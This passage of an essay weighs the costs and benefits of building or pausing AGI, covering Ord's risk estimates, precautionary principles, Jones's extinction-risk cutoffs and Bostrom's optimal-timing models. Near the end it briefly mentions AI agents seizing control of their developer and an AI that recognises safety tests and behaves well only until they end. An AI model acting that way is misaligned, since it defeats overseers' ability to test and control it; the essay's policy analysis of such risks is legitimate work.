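| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural events | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
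| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| AI whose goals conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |

Ord warned that any of these figures could easily be three times too high or too low. The risks other than AI add up to about 9%, and almost none of that comes from nature. Advanced technology might avert an asteroid impact, for example, but Ord and colleagues cite an estimate of about one in a billion per year for a large impact. People also might not need AGI to deflect an asteroid.

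Most of the 9% comes from engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers. AGI might help stop a pandemic by designing a vaccine within days. It might also help someone create the pathogen, in which case halting AI would reduce the risk of pandemics too. Leben's argument is supported only by the number of catastrophes AGI would prevent minus the number it would add. If AGI would prevent a third of the 9% and add nothing, the risk of doing without it for a century would be 3%, as in the worked example. The risk of extinction alone would be lower, because Ord's estimates include disasters that leave survivors.

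Later estimates don't clearly raise the figure. In 2024 Ord said that the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote the book and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while for pandemics and AI some changes had raised the risk and others had lowered it. The Metaculus forecasts of March 2026 imply a risk of only about 2 percentage points from all dangers other than AI up to 2100. Rendall cites the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which put the chance of extinction higher, at 10% per century. But Stern used that number to decide how much weight to give the distant future, and did not derive it from estimates for each danger.

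On Ord's figures, AGI would add a 10% risk of catastrophe this century and remove at most 9%, even if it prevented every other catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 0.38%, as the median superforecaster did in 2022, could reach the opposite conclusion, since AGI would then need to prevent only a small share of the other catastrophes to reduce the total risk.

### Never building and building later

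Leben's argument is strongest against a permanent ban. A small danger repeated in every century will eventually kill everyone, unless people find a way to reduce it. Rendall makes this point as a warning about technological development, but it is also a reason to build AGI if AGI would make later centuries safer.

Suppose that doing without AGI carries a 3% risk of extinction per century, and that the risk stays constant:

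| Time without AGI | Chance of extinction for want of it |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.3% |
| 50 years | 1.5% |
| 100 years | 3% |
| 350 years | 10% |
| 1,000 years | 26% |

If building AGI carries a one-time 10% risk and is safe afterwards, never building it becomes the more dangerous policy after about 350 years, assuming people find no other protection in that time. This is a real objection to a permanent ban but a poor one to a ten-year pause, which adds only 0.3% risk. If nature were the only other danger, the pause would add at most about 1 in 50,000, even on the generous assumption that AGI would prevent every natural catastrophe.

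To show that a pause is dangerous, Leben would need to identify a threat that could strike soon and that only AGI could stop. The heat death of the universe, the threat in Asimov's story, is so remote that waiting a thousand years to build a superintelligence would make no practical difference.

Economists have a general argument for waiting in such cases, called option value. When one choice is irreversible and people expect to learn more, the reversible choice has extra value because it keeps the other option open. For example, a government that leaves a rainforest standing can still clear it later, but it can't reverse the clearing. Likewise, a government that pauses AGI development can resume it later, as long as humanity survives the pause. Option value supports a pause but not a permanent ban, which gives up the option of building.

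### Prudence and insurance

There are better arguments for precaution than the catastrophe principle. In *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, Haller argues that even people who are unmoved by ethical arguments and unconvinced by models that predict catastrophe have prudential reasons for caution. His reasoning is like that of Pascal and the philosopher William James.

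Rendall explains how this can work with finite stakes. In an example he adapts from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor can treat a patient's acne with either of two drugs. One is sure to bring some relief. The other has a 90% chance of a complete cure and a 10% chance of killing the patient. The second drug will probably give the best result, but the doctor should still prescribe the first.

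Fire insurance works in a similar way. Suppose you have 60% confidence in an adviser who puts the yearly chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000, and 40% in one who says 1 in 1,000. If a policy costs $200 and would be worth $500,000 to you after a fire, its expected value is

(0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.001) × $500,000 = $230.

Insurance can be worth buying even when the adviser who says you won't need it is probably right. Likewise, someone who thinks the sceptics about AI are probably right may still have good reason to support precautions.

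Both examples depend on having a safe alternative. Buying insurance doesn't make a fire more likely, and acne isn't fatal. The second drug could be the prudent choice for a patient with a deadly disease, and someone AGI might cure is in much the same position. An argument from self-interest will therefore persuade some people to support a halt and others to oppose it.

### Gardiner's maximin rule

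The philosopher Stephen Gardiner bases precaution on the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024) repeats his example in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. One option will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the other will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the probabilities, you should choose the second option.

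As a general rule, maximin is far too cautious. It favours a gamble that pays 7 or 6 over one that pays 15 or 5, even if the chance of getting the 5 is only 1%. Gardiner therefore limits it, partly with conditions that he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people choosing care little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees.
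3. The options they reject have outcomes they could not accept.
4. The outcomes are realistic.

AI nearly meets the condition about probabilities because estimates vary so widely. Extinction is plainly an unacceptable outcome, and most of the researchers who fear it consider it realistic. But many people care a great deal about the gains that AGI might bring. A defender could reply, as the economist Jonathan Aldred does for environmental harms, that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them. That reply is close to Leben's premise that extinction is an infinite loss, so anyone who rejects the premise is likely to reject the reply too.

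Maximin also depends on the cautious option guaranteeing an acceptable outcome. If humanity might die out without AGI, then extinction is the worst outcome of both building it and halting, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. It favours a halt only if extinction caused by AGI is a realistic possibility and extinction from lacking it is not. That is hard to defend for a permanent ban, but much easier for a pause of a few years.

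*There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply to Gardiner, denies that his rule captures our judgements even in the central environmental cases, and argues that a variety of precautionary practices from navigation capture them better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes historical evidence that supports a similar conclusion. Steel studied supposed examples of excessive precaution and found that any rules regulators had imposed were mostly mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin, whereas long delays in responding to real dangers had often caused serious harm. His findings are a good argument for moderate precautions but a much weaker one for giving up AGI, which would mean sacrificing far more.

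### Catastrophic harm and AI regulation

Sunstein criticizes strong precautionary principles but doesn't reject precaution. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter of his book *Laws of Fear* (2005), he rebuilds the idea, starting with catastrophic risks. In his 2024 article, he considers a "Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle", which might justify aggressive measures against AI if its risks could be catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to the worst cases.

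He first looks for ways to avoid relying on maximin. Suppose a technology will cost society $500 million and bring benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion. Regulators can reject a ban without knowing the probabilities, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. This method fails when the cost could be anything from nothing to human extinction and the benefits are just as uncertain, which is roughly the situation with AGI.

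Sunstein warns that maximin has serious problems when removing the worst case would impose high costs, give up large benefits or create uncertain new risks. A permanent ban on AGI might do all three. A short pause would do so to a lesser extent, and requiring developers to test their models would do so even less.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) considers AI "a prime example" of a technology that calls for maximin. He argues against waiting for precise numbers and supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have set basic safety requirements for developers of frontier models. He also says most experts put the risk of extinction or its equivalent at 10% or more, but AI Impacts found a median of 5% with its general question.

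Strictly applied, though, maximin doesn't support a bill like SB 1047. Safety requirements may make extinction less likely, but it would still be possible, so the worst outcome is the same with or without the bill. Tokson's real reason for regulation is that it would reduce the probability of catastrophe. That is a good reason, but it is part of the finite argument, in which regulators also have to consider the rules' disadvantages.

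People can give extra weight to the worst case without ignoring probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends this approach, called risk-avoidance, as a better basis for the precautionary principle than uncertainty about the probabilities. As a simple illustration, suppose a cautious government counts every chance of extinction at twice its size. The 10% and 3% in the earlier example become 20% and 6%, and the number of lives that AGI must save to justify building it rises from 622 million to

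(0.14 × 8 billion) / 0.8 = 1.4 billion.

The government would still build AGI if it expected larger benefits than that, or if researchers brought the risk down far enough.

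## How much extinction risk could the benefits of AI justify?

A count of lives lost and saved leaves out much of what people hope for from AGI, above all greater wealth. Economists can compare wealth with survival because people trade one for the other whenever they buy a safer car or take a dangerous job for higher pay. The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this method to AI in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He asked how large a one-time chance of killing everyone would be worth taking if AGI would greatly speed up economic growth. He calls this the "Oppenheimer Question" in slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025).

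### Jones's risk cutoff

Jones imagines a planner who decides for everyone. Without AI, consumption per person grows by 2% a year, as it has in the United States for 150 years. With AI it grows by 10% a year, but there is a probability δ that the AI kills everyone at the start. If U is the total utility of a future in which people survive, and death counts as zero, the planner should build AI when

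(1 − δ) × U(with AI) > U(without AI).

The risk cutoff, the highest δ at which building is still worthwhile, is therefore

1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

The answer depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number called gamma (γ). When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2 and an eighth as much if γ is 3. As consumption grows, utility rises without limit if γ is 1 (known as logarithmic utility), but it can never exceed a fixed ceiling if γ is above 1.

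Jones estimates how close people already are to that ceiling using the value of a statistical life, the amount governments count as the benefit of preventing one death. This value is about $10 million in the United States. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that comes to $250,000 a year, about six times the average American's yearly consumption of $40,000.

With γ at 2 and today's consumption set at 1, a year with consumption c then has a utility of 7 − 1/c. A year today is worth 6, and a year of infinite wealth would be worth 7. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births, and by another 1% for deaths. At that combined rate of 2%, a permanent 7 is worth 7/0.02 = 350. The shortfall from the ceiling starts at 1 and shrinks as people get richer, so

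U(without AI) = 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

U(with AI) = 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 341.7

risk cutoff = 1 − 325/341.7 ≈ 4.9%.

Jones also considers an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich at once, and one that halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. These are his cutoffs:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
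|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth is hardly better than 10% growth. Jones told Stanford GSB (2024) that "we're all going to be as rich as Bill Gates" either way. With exactly logarithmic utility, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite wealth, a result Jones finds unappealing.

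The 5% median from AI Impacts' survey is almost exactly the cutoff for 10% growth when γ is 2. It is more than twice the cutoff when γ is 3 and a seventh of the cutoff when γ is near 1. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about whether to build AI because they value money differently. Jones cautions that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations.

### A much lower set of cutoffs

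Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask the same question in *The Economics of p(doom)* and arrive at far stricter limits. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the highest extinction risk they find justified is 45% for logarithmic utility, but only 0.28% when γ is 1.5, which they consider realistic, and about 0.001% when γ is 2. Jones's formula gives about 10% when γ is 1.5, even with slower growth.

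Most of the gap comes from the two models' different assumptions about how well off people already are. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption against the minimum needed to stay alive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ at 2, this puts today's utility at more than 99.99% of the ceiling, so AI can add almost nothing. It also makes a year of life worth about 47,000 times a year's consumption, compared with 6 times for Jones. People who valued their lives that highly would hardly ever risk driving to a restaurant. Jones's cutoffs are more believable because he fits them to choices that people and governments make about safety.

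### Why longer lives matter more than wealth

At a γ of 2, wealth can raise the utility of a year from 6 to at most 7, but an extra year of life adds at least 6. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2%, the cutoff would be about 26%. Raising growth to 10% as well would add only 3 percentage points.

Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as existential risk. People killed by cancer and people killed by an AI both lose the rest of their lives, so a planner can accept more of one risk to reduce the other. Jones points out in his slides that people who already live well "do not need a 4th flat screen TV" but do need more time to enjoy what they have.

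The high cutoffs therefore depend on a medical forecast. Halving the death rate at every age would be an extraordinary achievement, and Jones assumes it happens immediately. He also assumes that people couldn't get the same benefit from ordinary medical research or narrower AI. If they could, they would gain the extra years either way, and the cutoff would fall back towards 5%.

Caring more about the future can push the cutoff in either direction. Jones lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points and looks at the case of infinite consumption with γ at 2:

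| | Original discounting | Less discounting |
|---|---|---|
| AI does not change mortality | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| AI halves mortality | 30% | 91% |

If AI brings only wealth, a planner who discounts the future less will accept less extinction risk, and the highest acceptable risk approaches zero as the discount rate does. Ordinary growth would make later generations rich anyway, so AI only makes that wealth arrive sooner, while extinction would prevent those generations from ever living.

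The 91% cutoff depends on Jones's assumption that the birth rate is fixed, so that when fewer people die, the population grows faster forever. With less discounting, this makes the future with AI about 11 times as valuable, and a planner would accept up to a 91% risk of extinction to get it. Much of that gain consists of additional people, so someone who takes a person-affecting view has little reason to accept such a high risk. In another of Jones's examples, the number of births each year stays the same, so doubling life expectancy only doubles the population, and the cutoff is at most 50%.

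### Who decides, and for whom

Models with a single planner poorly describe how these decisions will be made. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones describes the AI laboratories as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each keeps racing because it expects the danger to exist whether or not it slows down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two such rivals. A planner counts the losses a catastrophe would cause both of them, while a developer that counts only its own loss will accept the same risk for half the prize, if development costs are left out. Competition gives developers a further reason to race, and that reason is strongest for those who worry most about a rival's safety standards.

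The few people who do decide may also be unusually tolerant of risk. Growiec and Prettner suspect that political leaders and the heads of AI companies are exceptionally willing to gamble, and Jones wonders in his slides whether entrepreneurs would accept the 33% risk that logarithmic utility can justify. Nobody has shown that these people's tolerance for risk is a good guide to what the public would accept.

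Even a planner who wanted to respect everyone's wishes would not find a single cutoff. Poorer people gain more from growth. If γ is 2, Jones's formula gives these cutoffs for 10% growth:

| Consumption | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|
| Half the US average | 10% |
| The US average | 4.9% |
| Twice the US average | 2.4% |

Most of the world's people consume less than the average American, so a worldwide cutoff might be higher than Jones's, but only if they share in the growth. A poor person who faces the danger without receiving any of the wealth has a cutoff of zero. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) shows that households who expect the owners of AI to take the gains may want to veto its development, even if the owners would gain enough to compensate them. Households would not have this reason for a veto if they could buy stakes in AI companies beforehand.

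Jones also counts a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people would disagree, and he acknowledges that their view could lead to lower cutoffs. They have a good reason to disagree, because survivors can have children and rebuild, as they did after past plagues and wars. Growiec and Prettner add that evolution should have made us more averse to a risk that everyone shares than to the same risk faced by each person independently.

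Suppose that extinction causes an additional loss of 325 units of utility, as much as the whole future without AI is worth. At a γ of 2, the cutoff for 10% growth falls from 4.9% to 2.5%, and the cutoff with halved mortality falls from 29% to 17%. Both cutoffs are much stricter but still not close to zero.

### A risk that continues

In the calculations so far, humanity takes the gamble once and is safe afterwards. The working paper also contains a simpler model in which the danger continues for as long as people use the AI. Jones assumes growth of 10% a year and asks how long people should keep using it. They should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

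With a 1% risk per year, that ratio is 10. A year of life is worth 6 today and becomes more valuable as people get richer, so they should run the AI for a while:

| γ | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With a 2% risk per year, the ratio is 5, which is already below 6, so for all three values of γ people should never switch the AI on. Jones says he made up both rates of risk to illustrate the model. No survey could reliably distinguish 1% a year from 2%, yet with logarithmic utility people should run the AI for 40 years if the risk is 1% and not at all if it is 2%.

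In this model the economy stops growing when the AI is off, which exaggerates the benefit of running it. In an extension on the Effective Altruism Forum, Houlden (2024) instead assumes that the economy grows by 2% a year without the AI. With nearly logarithmic utility and a 1% yearly extinction risk, the best length of time to run the AI then falls from 37 years to 15. In some other cases, the change leads the planner not to use AI at all.

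### What if safety research lowers the risk?

Houlden also modeled a pause before people used the AI. He assumed that the AI would bring 30% growth and that a six-month pause would lower its yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause made people better off only when γ was low and either the discount rate was also low or the risk fell to 0.9%. Otherwise, they lost more by waiting for the growth than they gained in safety.

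He then searched for the best length of pause and found that in many cases it was zero. In August 2025 he announced that the code for this search was wrong. It had settled on solutions that were better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall, and the corrected code found that some pauses were worthwhile. His original results are therefore not evidence that it is usually best not to pause.

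Jones himself says that it may be best to delay AI while its risk can still fall, and to apply his cutoffs afterwards. A risk below the cutoff shows only that building now is better than never building. Suppose that AI would carry a 4% risk today but a 1% risk after five years of safety research, during which the economy grows by 2% a year. With γ at 2, Jones's model gives these expected utilities:

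| | AI brings 10% growth | AI also halves mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Never build | 325 | 325 |
| Build now, with a 4% risk | 328 | 439.7 |
| Build in five years, with a 1% risk | 335.5 | 439.8 |

If AI brings only growth, waiting is clearly best, even though the 4% extinction risk is below the cutoff. If AI also halves mortality, waiting and building now are almost equally good, because people whom AI would have saved die during the wait. The prospect of longer lives therefore raises the risk worth taking and makes delay more harmful.

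A pause improves safety only if someone uses the time well. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a research group, in which development at full speed carries a 75% risk that people permanently lose control of AI. In Gan's model, slowing down without learning anything increases the risk, because risky systems are in use for more months. If a laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops the same models up to a year late, the risk falls to 8%, provided that the research is productive enough. Nobody has measured how productive it is.

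### What safety is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones assumes that someone will build AI and asks how much to pay to make it safer. A value of $10 million for a statistical life doesn't mean that any particular person would sell their life for that sum. It means that 100 people who each face a 1% risk of death, and so expect one death among them, would together pay $10 million to remove it. For each person, that is

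1% × $10 million = $100,000,

which is more than the yearly US GDP per person of about $85,000. If the danger will arrive at some point in the next 20 years, the country could spend about 5% of GDP every year to avoid it, provided that the money removed the whole risk.

Jones compares this with Covid-19. Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP, largely because they cut back on work, travel and shopping, in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. If they would give up that much to avoid a 0.3% risk of death, a 1% risk from AI should justify giving up at least as much. The comparison shows that people will make large sacrifices for safety, but not how large they should be. The pandemic was fairly short, and Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

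Jones's model includes how well the spending works. In the baseline, a 1% risk of extinction arrives in ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75%. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which leaves a risk of 0.67%.

Since nobody knows these quantities, he ran 10 million simulations and drew each quantity at random from a range:

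| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Risk without safety spending | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 0–100% |
| Share of that removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | 0–99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 5–20 |

The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. The best amount is zero when the risk is very small or when spending does little to reduce it. In the baseline, it would fall to zero if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending were only a fifth as effective. When Jones let the risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

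These amounts are too high given the value Jones himself places on a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. The amounts are too high because his condition for the best amount compares the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of one year. If all ten years of cost are counted, the best amount in the baseline is zero, and spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4%. At the surveyed researchers' median of 5%, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. The simulations use the same condition, so their average is also too high.

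The case for large spending still holds after this correction, but it depends more on the size of the risk and on how effective the spending is. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion, according to Gilson, or about $860 per American. At $10 million per life, spending that sum once is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 12,000. If Americans valued everyone else's lives as highly as their own, a reduction of 1 in 260,000 would be enough. In Jones's baseline, the money would not achieve the 1 in 12,000 reduction, but he chose the baseline's figures for effectiveness without any data on what safety research achieves. The first few billion dollars may also reduce the risk much more than the last few billion.

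None of these calculations depends on the value of future generations. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already requires governments to spend much more on preventing catastrophes from nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They think this is a better basis for policy in a democracy than an appeal to the far future, which would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

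### Spending without stopping

Someone who would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death might still not want to halt AI, because a halt would also give up all the wealth and longer life that AI might bring. A planner who would accept up to a 29% risk of extinction, and who faces a 5% risk, should build AI but should also fund any research that lowers the 5% at a low enough cost. Jones lists slowing down as only one possible way to spend money on reducing the risk, and he suggests a tax on AI chips to fund safety research.

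Laboratories could also do more safety work without delaying their models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a laboratory that takes computing power for safety research from its customers instead of from the development of new models. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the dangerous period, but every new capability arrives on schedule. A 75% risk of losing control at full speed falls to 51%, and a 25% risk falls to 14%.

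Whether a planner should then go ahead still depends on the cutoff. If losing control meant extinction, a 14% risk would be acceptable to a planner who expected AI to halve mortality, but not to one with a γ of 2 who expected only faster growth. A 51% risk would be too high for both, and both should refuse to build AI if neither more money nor more time could reduce it.

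## Stopping for good or waiting for safety

Leben's table has one row for building AGI and one for not building it. Pascal could reduce his own choice to two rows, because death ends the chance to believe. But a government that doesn't build AGI this year can still build it next year. Whether it should wait depends on how much safer AGI would become in the meantime and on how many people would die before it arrived.

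### The value of finding out first

The option value of waiting is easy to illustrate with numbers. Suppose researchers think it equally likely that AGI is safe and that it carries a 20% risk of extinction. AGI would save 1 billion lives if it went well, and extinction would kill 8 billion people. The average risk is 10%, so the expected gain from building now is

(0.9 × 1 billion) − (0.1 × 8 billion) = 100 million lives.

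That is better than never building. But suppose a few years of research would show which view was right. If AGI proved safe, people would build it and save 1 billion lives. If it proved dangerous, they would leave it alone, because building it would then mean an expected loss of 800 million. Waiting is therefore worth

(0.5 × 1 billion) + (0.5 × 0) = 500 million lives,

before subtracting the people who die during the wait and whom AGI would have saved. If there are fewer than 400 million of them, waiting is better than building now.

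Waiting has this value only because extinction is irreversible, and only if researchers can find the answer without building the dangerous system. A complete halt might prevent some of that research.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model an economy that can adopt a more productive but possibly harmful technology one sector at a time, while people learn how dangerous it is. The best policy is usually to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, then the faster the technology improves, the more slowly it should be adopted. Firms that don't bear all the damage adopt it too quickly. The model applies less well to extinction, because no one would be left to learn from it.

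### Bostrom's surgery

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, replies that everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds it, and that about 170,000 people already die every day. He rejects the comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette in favor of one to heart surgery. A patient with severe heart disease may die during the operation, but will die of the disease without it.

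His simplest model takes a person-affecting view and compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People now alive have an average of about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they lived. That corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

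(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The cutoffs are higher if it also made each year of life better:

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

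Jones's cutoff is only about 30% even when he assumes that AI halves mortality and makes everyone infinitely rich. Bostrom's is much higher, mainly because he assumes lives 35 times as long and, in this model, gives a year in the distant future the same weight as next year.

### How long to wait

Bostrom then lets people choose a launch date. Until the launch, 2.5% of them die each year, which matches a life expectancy of 40 years. Meanwhile, safety research cuts the remaining risk of extinction by a fixed percentage each year.

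Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. After one year the risk is 45%, so the chance of a successful launch has risen by a tenth, from 50% to 55%. Only 2.5% of people die during that year, so waiting is worthwhile. If the risk starts at 5%, a year's research lowers it to 4.5%. The chance of success then rises by only about half a percent, while 2.5% of people still die, so launching at once is better.

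In general, people should launch when the risk falls to

(d − s) / (d + r),

where d is the yearly death rate before the launch, s is the rate after a successful one, and r is the rate at which the risk declines. A decline of 10% a year corresponds to an r of about 0.105, so the launch point is

(0.025 − 0.0007) / (0.025 + 0.105) ≈ 19%.

These are some of the delays that Bostrom's model recommends:

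| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

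The figure of 31.4 years is a correction. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* had mistakenly printed 14.3 years there as well, as a reader who rebuilt the model pointed out in a comment on the paper.

Both very slow and very fast safety research favour an early launch. With a starting risk of 50%, research that cuts the risk by 1% a year removes only half a percentage point in the first year, too little to justify the deaths that occur during the wait. Research that cuts it by 90% a year brings the risk down to 5% after one year and 0.5% after two, so further waiting soon gains little. The longest waits come at intermediate rates, when research is fast enough to be worth waiting for but takes years to bring the risk down to a low level.

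An optimal launch in this model can still be extremely dangerous. At the launch point of 19%, the expected death toll is about 1.5 billion of the 8 billion people now alive.

The recommendations also depend on how people value extra years. In Bostrom's later versions, people discount the future by 3% a year, then also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, and finally value each additional year somewhat less than the one before. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delays are:

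| Version of the model | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Launch now | 9.4 years |
| With discounting | 29.1 years | 11.3 years |
| Life also twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| Extra years also worth less | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

If safety research is reasonably productive, the recommended wait stays between about 7 and 11 years. If safety research is slow, the recommendation changes from launching immediately to waiting a generation and back again, although nothing about the AI has changed.

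### A short pause at the end

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could then test the real system and use it to help them. He expects progress to slow again once they have solved the easier problems. In one scenario where AGI is available immediately, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the following five years and 2% after that.

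Under this schedule, a 20% risk falls to 14% after 3.6 months and to 10% after 1.3 years. Waiting another five years would lower it only to 8%, and about 12% of the population would die in that time at the model's death rate. The best pause is therefore 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20%, compared with 3.6 months if it starts at 5% and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. All three pauses end exactly when Bostrom assumes research slows down, so their lengths depend largely on his guesses about research.

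He also considers what happens if people can speed up AGI's arrival. Suppose it would normally take ten years and the starting risk is again 20%. If people could get AGI immediately, the best plan would be to get it, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to pause briefly before using it at full scale.

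This plan's weak point is that the model places all the danger at launch. In Christiano's takeover scenario, AI agents seize control of the company that built them, which could happen while researchers are still testing the system. If much of the risk comes from having AGI in the laboratory at all, hurrying to build it brings the danger sooner, and pausing afterwards may be too late.

A fixed pause also doesn't adjust to what people learn during it. Bostrom's most elaborate model adds safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The people in charge don't know at first whether that risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. They launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens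 the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. People are better off with the tests in both cases, provided the people in charge act on the results and the AI can't recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. If the rules exempted national security, research might move from companies to the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance suddenly when the pause ended, leaving people no chance to adapt to weaker systems first. Enforcing a worldwide ban might also require a dangerous concentration of power.

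A temporary pause could also become permanent, because the people in charge might decide each year that the next year would be a better time to resume research.

Bostrom is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead over its rivals to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new enforcement agency, and it ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks leads are now only a few months long, shorter than the 1.3-year pause that is often optimal in his model. A pause that long would need rivals or governments to cooperate, which would bring back many of the dangers on his list.

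He doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures are, and he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The list is a good reason to design a pause carefully. To show that a pause would do more harm than good, someone would have to compare these dangers with the risk the pause would remove.

### Objections to the surgery comparison

Unlike a patient who can refuse an operation, nobody could opt out of an AI launch that might kill everyone. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström thinks that a solid majority of the world's people should give informed consent first, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He suspects that most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in exchange for a 1,000-year lifespan, would find the question absurd and not name a figure.

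Häggström also objects to Bostrom's use of the person-affecting view, a surprising choice for a philosopher known for emphasising the lives of future people. Bostrom says openly that he is leaving future generations for later work. Häggström calls this "a kind of deniability clause", because Bostrom can present the results as mere calculations while politicians and AI companies treat them as advice.

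The AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that the model misrepresents even people now alive, because besides long and pleasant lives they want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it is worth exploring because it might form part of a more plausible view. He agreed that concern for children favours a later launch, but pointed out that concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He said the wish for humanity to survive belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk.

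That last reply is a large concession, because people alive today want humanity to survive, and that wish is not about any particular relative. How strong the wish is remains unclear. Another reader cited research by Schubert and colleagues, who found that people did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way.

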